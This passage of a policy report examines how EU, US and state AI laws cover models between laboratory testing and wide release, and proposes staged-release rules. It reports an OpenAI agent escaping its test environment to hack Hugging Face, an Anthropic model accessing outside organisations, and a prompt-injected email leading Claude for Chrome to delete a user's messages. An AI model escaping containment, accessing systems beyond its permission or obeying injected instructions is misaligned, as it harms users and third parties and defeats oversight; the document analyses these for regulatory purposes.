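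Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not one. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model until they reach the market. A developer can therefore test a new model in its laboratory mostly free of the Act's requirements. It can't extend this freedom to public testing by calling the product a beta, because free supply can count as market release whatever the label, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Outside a sandbox, the Act provides no supervised stage between the laboratory and release for a general chatbot.

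The Amsterdam firm's hiring tool qualifies for Article 60 even if the firm builds it on OpenAI's general-purpose model. Once the high-risk duties apply, the firm and OpenAI will need a written agreement on the information and technical access the firm requires to comply. An employer who turned ChatGPT itself into a hiring tool would become that tool's provider and could also apply for a test. OpenAI would then have to supply documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn ChatGPT into a high-risk system.

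The second is the depression chatbot, if the company sells it as a treatment and medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. If the company sold the same software as a companion, Article 60 would not cover it, though lonely and depressed people would still use it.

### Article 55 and the code of practice

After release, a provider's duties under the Act depend on how powerful its model is. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, images or video is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes the model also carries *systemic risk*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety,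 rights or society.

RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the main duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn these duties into detailed commitments. The code is voluntary, and a company that follows it is not automatically in compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter works roughly like this:

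1. Before release, the provider identifies the risks, evaluates the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Independent outside evaluators also test the model. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can skip this step only if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.
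3. The provider sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable.
4. After release, it monitors the model and repeats lighter evaluations at *trigger points*, which it can define by time, computing power or the number of people with access.
5. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe.

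The AI Office does not approve the model at any of these steps. If it believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The public could then have access to the model for three weeks before the office receives the complete explanation of why it is safe.

The code deals with scale better than Article 60 does. Its list of risk sources includes the number of end-users, interactions with other AI systems and a model's ability to detect evaluation. It also gives outside evaluators free access after release to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

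The code is much weaker on everyday harms. It mentions public mental health as an example of something a systemic risk might affect, but not among the four risks every provider must consider. A provider could reasonably have decided that the flattering version of GPT-4o posed no systemic risk, in which case the code would not have required the provider to measure flattery. The code also lists monitoring methods only as examples, such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws and searches of public forums. It does not require a provider to follow the same users for a year.

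### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

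The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels may be the Office's best chance of learning about faults that appear only in wide use, because a company with 50,000 customers will see failures that no evaluator thought to test for.

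The EU AI Office's first difficult case concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and demanded more information. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

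Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Some argue that a model still in development falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, so its developer has no obligations under Article 55. Others point out that the article expressly mentions risks from development and that, under the code, providers should also manage risks before release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even a model that a company never releases publicly. The Commission's guidance counts some internal use as release.

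The Commission has the stronger case if the model is already on the EU market or the company relies on it for its ordinary business. For a new model that has never left testing, the wording favours the developer. The Act may therefore have the least control over a new model while its capabilities are still unknown.

The Office also has new powers over products such as ChatGPT, which it supervises directly. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections, fines and periodic penalties, and the Office can also order a company to preserve data. But a chatbot that isn't high-risk has few duties under the Act beyond the bans and transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. If an inspector found that ChatGPT made people dependent on it, the Office might therefore have no breach to penalise.

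### Monitoring high-risk systems under Article 72

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as people use it, to check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This duty is broader than the code's monitoring because it covers ordinary failures such as biased rankings.

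This *post-market monitoring* follows a plan in the system's technical documentation. To give providers more flexibility, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The high-risk duties for hiring tools begin three months later, which leaves small firms little time to design their monitoring around the guidance.

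Monitoring after release covers many more applicants than the test, so it can find effects that the test was too small to detect. Suppose the Amsterdam firm's customers handle 60,000 applications a year after release, 12,000 of them from people over 55. The test would probably have missed a rise in the older applicants' rejection rate from 70 to 75 per cent. Released products usually have no random split, so the firm would see the rejection rate but could not tell whether the tool had caused it. If its customers kept a random tenth of applications free of rankings, the firm could detect the same rise with about 7,100 older applicants in total, which would take roughly seven months.

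Article 72 does not require such a comparison group, so the Commission should recommend one in its guidance. The article does not cover general chatbots, and it will not apply to hiring tools released before December 2027 until their design changes significantly.

### Early access and incident reports in the United States

The US government tries to examine the most powerful models before the public gets them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's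 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. After seeing Anthropic lose its best models for 19 days, other developers will probably not feel free to refuse the government's requests.

Thirty days is enough for specialists to check whether a model helps people attack computer networks or make weapons. Government testers may also know of threats that a company doesn't. But only a small group uses the model during this period, so the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves over months of use or with millions of users. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests either, because as of early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

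California and New York rely on developers to report incidents after they happen. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

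Both laws focus on catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reportable incidents also include some less deadly events, such as an injury that follows a developer's loss of control over a model. But if the depression chatbot put 1,000 of its ten million users in hospital in a year, these would be 1,000 separate events. Most of the patients' doctors would not know about the other cases, and the developer could argue that no case was a critical safety incident.

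| Arrangement | Most likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the code | Dangerous abilities that evaluators look for | Gradual harm to ordinary users |
| AI Office powers | Problems that customers, staff or the public report | Harm that nobody recognises |
| Article 72 | Common faults in high-risk systems | Faults in general chatbots |
| Early US government access | Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Effects of wide or long use |
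| California and New York reports | Single grave events | Many small, scattered harms |

### How developers release in stages

Developers fill part of the gap through staged release. A company usually starts with its own staff, then adds invited testers, and then opens the product to a growing share of customers. At each stage it tracks measures such as complaints, unsafe replies and successful attacks. If these worsen, it can pause the expansion or return to an earlier version. The code lists gradual expansion of access as one possible safeguard but does not require it.

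Anthropic's release of Claude for Chrome in 2025 is a well-documented example. The browser extension lets the model click, type and fill in forms on websites. Its main danger is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious email said the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the model deleted them without asking.

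| Stage in 2025 | Who had access | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | Internal testers | Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them |
| From late August | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, with a waiting list for others | A pilot to find attacks that controlled tests had missed |
| From late November | All Max subscribers | About 1% of attacks succeeded against a new model, in a different and harder test |
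| From December | All paying subscribers | Wider release, still as a beta |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) describes 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The company also blocked the extension from some categories of website, such as financial services, and made the model ask permission before risky actions such as purchases. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) acknowledges that even a 1 per cent attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

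The expansion followed a large improvement in the most important measure, as it should in a staged release. But Anthropic did not announce beforehand what attack success rate would allow the next stage or make it withdraw the extension, so outsiders can't tell whether 1 per cent met an existing standard or the company chose the standard after seeing the result. Even with more careful measurement, a quiet pilot would have been weak evidence about attacks on a popular product, because criminals have little reason to prepare traps for a tool with 1,000 users.

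A company can fairly easily roll back a model that runs on its own servers. But rollback can't make up for very short release stages, because the flattering version of GPT-4o had reached all its users before OpenAI withdrew it.

### Proposals to close the gap

Regulators could limit early releases by the number of users instead of by months. A provider might open a new chatbot to 100,000 people, publish its findings, then expand to a million. This would suit small firms better than the six-month limit, because a firm with 2,000 customers could test for as long as it needed. Large developers would object that every pause delays a useful product and sends customers to rivals abroad.

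The delay could be short for rare harms that appear quickly. The 30,000 person-years needed to catch the one-in-10,000 harm would take 110 days to accumulate with 100,000 regular users and 11 days with a million. A user limit alone would not reveal dependence that takes nine months to develop, so some users would also have to be observed for a minimum period. A user limit also makes little sense for weapons risks, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

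Harms that develop slowly need a different approach, such as the conditional approval used for medicines in Europe. Regulators there sometimes approve a promising drug on incomplete evidence, on condition that the company finishes further studies. The approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. The provider of a companion chatbot could similarly receive permission to sell it for one year, on condition that the company follows several thousand users and reports on their loneliness, dependence and mental health.

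Such studies are expensive, and companies that are already selling a product have little reason to finish them. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined drugs approved under a similar American scheme and found that, of 104 applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. An automatic expiry date would address this, since a company that delivered nothing would lose its permission. AI products also change so often that a study may describe a version nobody uses any more, but researchers can reduce this problem by following the same people through several versions and recording when each update arrived. The cost is still a good reason to limit this duty to products that people use heavily for emotional or medical support. The EU would also have to create a new approval for general chatbots, which currently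 need none.

Researchers could do some of this work sooner if they had access to usage data. The code gives outside evaluators access to models but not to people's conversations, so they can study what a chatbot might do but not what it has done. Privacy is a serious objection to sharing conversations, because people tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and crimes, and removing their names may not hide who they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search records without names, and reporters identified one user from her searches within days.

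Researchers can count how often something happens without copies of users' conversations. They could run their analysis on the company's computers and receive only totals, after an independent reviewer had checked that no total described just a few people. For questions that require reading whole conversations, they could ask users to donate their own. Donors would not be typical users, and a conversation may contain other people's private information, so this method should only supplement the totals. A regulator would also have to check that the company had kept complete records.

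This evidence doesn't help users if a provider can ignore it. Under the code, a provider commits to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable, but the provider defines what is acceptable. A law could require the provider to name in advance the results that would trigger withdrawal, such as a given rate of dangerous advice, and let an authority enforce those triggers. Sudden withdrawal can also hurt people, as it did Replika's users, so a companion chatbot might need a few weeks' notice and support for its users unless the danger is immediate.

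The duty would be nearly useless for a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can download it, run it without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards. Open models with systemic risk are still subject to the additional duties, according to the Commission's FAQ, but no EU order can delete the copies, so the only effective time to act is before publication. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can monitor use and switch the model off, and publish the weights only after a set period without serious problems. The code lists this sequence as a possible safeguard. Making it compulsory would delay researchers and small firms that rely on open models, so it should apply only to models powerful enough to carry systemic risk. The rule would not stop a developer outside the EU from publishing weights that Europeans can download, but it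 would keep developers that sell in Europe from irreversibly releasing weights before this trial period.
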